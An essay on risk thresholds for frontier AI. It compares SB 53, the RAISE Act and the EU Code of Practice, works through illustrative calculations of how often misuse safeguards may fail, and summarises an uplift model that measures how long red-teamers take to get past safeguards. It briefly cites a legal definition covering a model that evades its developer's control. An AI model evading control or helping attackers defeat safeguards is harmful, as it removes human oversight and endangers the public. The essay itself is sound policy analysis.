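*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI developers and regulators adopt similar limits. A risk threshold specifies how likely and how severe a harm must be before it is unacceptable. Developers' existing thresholds are based on model capabilities, which are easier to test than risk but indicate it imperfectly, because risk also depends on who attacks and how well prepared society is.

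Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first choose risk thresholds, then use them to set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with each. When deciding whether to release a model, companies should rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They may also compare a risk estimate with the risk threshold, but only as one consideration among several. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates became more reliable. At present, they argue, there are too few past incidents, and people understand too little about why AI systems fail.

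That caution is reasonable, but a capability threshold can't determine the permitted failure rate for a model that has already crossed it. Testers know that GPT-6.2 Astra needs strong safeguards against cyber misuse. They can use a risk threshold to decide how strong, because keeping the risk below a given level limits how often the safeguards can fail.

The threshold should normally apply to the risk that a model adds, since some people would attempt the same harm without it. Measuring that added risk requires a baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that if each company includes its competitors' future models in the baseline, each can justify acting recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

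Other industries don't offer an obvious number to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

### What the laws define

As of late 2026, the main laws and codes for advanced AI define which harms count as catastrophic or systemic but do not set a maximum probability for them.

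California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack that a person closely directs, although this is one of the main kinds of misuse that developers try to prevent.

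The law sets no minimum probability for a harm to count as "material". Large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish a framework explaining how they assess them. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to some of the law's definitions, but the definition of catastrophic risk is not one of them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's text begins with the same words as California's, and Davis Polk notes that both laws require developers to explain how they set their thresholds.

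New York could still add a number later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. In May 2026 a state senator introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill was in committee that month (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). If it passed, the office would have to decide what "unreasonable" means.

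The European Union's AI Act requires measures for the most capable general-purpose models to take account of both the severity and the probability of a risk. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets no maximum probability. It calls for companies to define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and their own criteria for accepting risk.

### Calculating the permitted failure rate

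Since none of these texts gives a tolerable probability, any calculation has to assume one. Let R be the tolerable yearly probability of a catastrophe and N the number of serious attempts a year (on the dam charts, N is the number of deaths). Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and c the chance that an attempt that gets past them leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

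As in the earlier formula for extra catastrophes, the expected number a year is a simple product, N × p × c. When this is small and failures are independent, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one. If failures are linked, the probability can be much lower than the expected number, but it is never higher. The developer can therefore stay within the limit by keeping N × p × c no higher than R, which gives:

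p ≤ R ÷ (N × c)

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 1 in 10,000, N is 100,000 and c is 0.001. Then N × c is 100, and p can be at most 0.0001 ÷ 100, or one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million independent trials without a failure.

Each trial has to be a complete attempt, since p is a rate per attempt, and an attempt may involve hundreds of queries. If a human red-teamer needed an hour per attempt, three million attempts would take about 1,500 years of full-time work. Programs could run the trials faster, but they could replace human red-teamers only if they attacked as well as the people the developer is worried about.

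The safeguards would also have to be much better than the limit to pass. If their true failure rate were exactly one in a million, they would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. To have a 90% chance of passing, they would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28 million.

The answer depends just as much on c, which nobody can measure directly. The next table keeps R and N the same and changes c by a factor of ten in each direction:

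| Chance that a failure leads to catastrophe (c) | Permitted failure rate (p) | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

An error in c or N therefore changes the size of the required test by the same factor. These illustrative inputs describe an extremely dangerous combination of model and attackers, which would cause 100 catastrophes a year without safeguards. With 100 serious attempts a year instead of 100,000, the permitted rate would be 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 clean trials would be enough, which a developer could realistically run. Better evidence about the number of attackers could therefore be worth more than millions of extra tests.

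### If the safeguards always fail

A worst-case analyst sets p to 1, which assumes that the safeguards fail. Release is then acceptable only if N × c is at most R, and improving the safeguards can't help. If c is 0.001, the developer could tolerate only one serious attempt every ten years. With 100,000 attempts a year, c would have to be at most one in a billion.

The developer can meet the first condition by limiting access. Suppose it gives only 10,000 approved users access to the model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of making a serious attempt in a given year (also illustrative). N would be 0.01, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 100,000 even if every attempt got past the model's own safeguards. But this assumes that the developer approves the right people and that nobody steals their accounts, so the analyst has to estimate how often vetting fails instead of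 how often the filters do.

Proving that c is below one in a billion is harder still, because no experiment could measure such a small chance directly. The developer would have to show that the model gives no useful help, or that an attacker with its help would still face a barrier it can't get them past. This is possible for some models and some kinds of harm. For a model that clearly helps and that anyone can use, the worst-case rule amounts to a ban on release.

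### How many deaths, and how many models

In the example, R is the same as the dam limit for a failure that kills up to ten people. Most people would expect a stricter limit for a larger catastrophe. Extending the dam authorities' sloping line, and keeping N at 100,000 and c at 0.001, gives these rates:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | R on the sloping line | Permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
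| 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The last row goes far beyond the death tolls the dam authorities had in mind. If the line levelled off at 1,000 deaths, as Reclamation's does, the permitted rate for a million deaths would be 1 in 100 million. Either way, no practical test could confirm that the rate was met with these values of N and c. The developer would also have to reduce N or c, for example by restricting the most dangerous topics to approved users.

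A regulator must also decide whether R applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. Dam limits apply to each dam, and different people usually live below different dams, but AI models from every developer expose the same people to risk. If society will tolerate a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and ten equally risky models are available, each model is allowed only 1 in 100,000, so its permitted failure rate is also ten times lower. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar adjustment for American rocket launches, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

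### The uplift model

The formula treats safeguards as either holding or failing. In practice, they often just take time to defeat, and some attackers give up. Clymer and colleagues account for this with an "uplift model," which converts the time needed to get past the safeguards into expected harm.

It starts from the risk in a given situation:

risk = a × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a success. P(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The uplift is the risk with the protected AI assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

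To find P(t) for the protected assistant, the developer starts with the curve for an unprotected one and adds the time attackers spend getting past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and can use two answers a day, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If red-teamers need another 60 days to get past the safeguards on all 60 requests, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 90 days.

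The next table shows an illustrative case with 1,000 attempts a year. In this case, progress that would take one month without the safeguards takes three months with them, and three months' progress takes twelve. Attackers who give up after a month get less than two weeks' worth of progress, which Clymer and colleagues assume is too little to succeed.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
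|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 3 months | 25% | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.0025 | 0.082 | 0.0075 |

Without safeguards, the assistant would add about 0.08 successes a year, or one every 12 or 13 years. With them, it would add 0.005, or one every 200 years. The safeguards remove about 94% of the added risk, but the remainder is still 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. If each success killed 1,000 people, the assistant with safeguards would add five expected deaths a year.

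Most of the inputs come from expert judgment:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Experts |
| How long attackers will spend | Experts |
| Damage from each success | Experts |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Experts |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Number of requests an attacker makes per day | Experts, using the same tests |
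| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests, with some expert adjustments |

Only the last input comes mainly from testing the safeguards. Experts still have to allow for methods that red-teamers can't legally try, such as some ways of getting around identity checks. The developer also has to extrapolate from the red-teamers' results to longer efforts than theirs.

Small changes in the experts' answers can greatly change the estimated uplift. If 10% of the attackers in the example were willing to spend a year, instead of 5%, and the share who quit after a month fell to 65%, the uplift would rise by half. Doubling the number of attempts would double the uplift. More red-teaming wouldn't reveal errors in either of these estimates.

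Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. They assume, for instance, that the number of attempts stays constant and that attempts are independent. The first is particularly hard to make cautious because nobody knows how many people a more capable model might attract. They call their work "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that an overly cautious estimate could burden companies needlessly.

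They also use the model to simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the limit, so a developer who responds within one month has time to act. The simulation makes the worst-case assumption that p becomes 1, but only until the developer restricts access. Clymer and colleagues accept that the argument is hard to make if a few requests can cause serious harm.

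### Choosing R

A company that profits from a release is poorly suited to choose R, because most of the possible victims are other people. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate choice, though they encourage companies to experiment with thresholds in the meantime. FERC takes the same view of dam owners in its guidelines. Reclamation sets guidelines for its own dams, but it is a public agency, and it states that it is not claiming what society should accept.

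Regulators would have to choose between imperfect methods. They can base the limit on risks people already accept, but FERC quotes the objection that this treats "whatever tradeoffs people have been forced to accept" as acceptable. They can ask people directly what risks they would accept, although the public has little experience of such small probabilities. They can also compare costs and benefits, as maritime regulators did by taking a benefit-to-risk ratio from aviation and estimating benefits from companies' revenues. Koessler and colleagues think that would work poorly for AI, because revenues may not reflect advances such as scientific discoveries.

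Unlike most dam failures, an engineered epidemic could harm people far outside a state or national regulator's jurisdiction, including in countries that had no part in choosing R and get few of the benefits. This is a good reason for governments to agree on a limit internationally, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to each company until they do.

### Checking the estimate

No single organization has all the information needed to check whether a model meets R, regardless of who chooses it. As Koessler and colleagues note, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on attackers. A regulator could therefore provide a range for N, and the developer could provide the evidence for p. Independent experts would be better placed than either to judge c. Koessler and colleagues also suggest giving different assessors different steps of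 an attack, so that no one can easily adjust the total to get a convenient answer.

The testers' incentives matter too. Clymer and colleagues advise against using red-teamers who own shares in the developer, since they would gain from a release, and recommend paying testers well for defeating the safeguards.

The law requires little of this so far. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, which is a weaker test than whether the protocols were good enough. Under the final law, a large developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors and summarize how much they were involved. New York's new office could require more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for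 Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the office will have broad powers to make and enforce rules.

An outside check can also become a formality. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. They criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on tests at release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. By that standard, a reviewer should ask how the developer built and trained the model as well as how many attacks its safeguards stopped.

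### For and against a public number

A public limit could give a false impression of precision. A developer who revised N from 100,000 to 10,000 and c from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the permitted failure rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 without improving anything. If the rule were a strict limit, every company would have a reason to look for experts who favored the lower figures. Koessler and colleagues consider this one of the main arguments against risk thresholds, along with the difficulty of estimating AI risks at all.

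The problem is serious, but keeping the number secret doesn't solve it. A company that releases a dangerous model has already accepted some chance of catastrophe, whether or not it has calculated it. If the limit and the inputs are public, outsiders can at least see that the estimate is low mainly because c is small, and ask for evidence supporting that value. A limit that a regulator sets in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

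Coarse ranges would reduce the false precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of AI risks to the nearest order of magnitude when there is little past data. A regulator could then require the upper end of the range to be below R. Developers who knew less about their risks would have wider ranges and find the limit harder to meet, giving them a reason to gather better evidence.

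The case for keeping some details private is stronger, because a published account of which attacks came closest to succeeding would help attackers. SB 53 already lets developers redact their public documents to protect public safety, trade secrets or national security, provided they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Under a similar rule, a developer could publish its ranges for N, p and c but show the underlying tests only to the regulator.

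Some people will object to any number that seems to permit deaths. FERC argues that dams always carry some risk, so it is better to discuss a tolerable level than to ignore the risk or assume it is zero. A public limit doesn't have to be right the first time. The Bureau of Reclamation issued its guidelines as interim in 1997 and has revised them several times since. An AI regulator could likewise start with a provisional R and a date for reviewing it.
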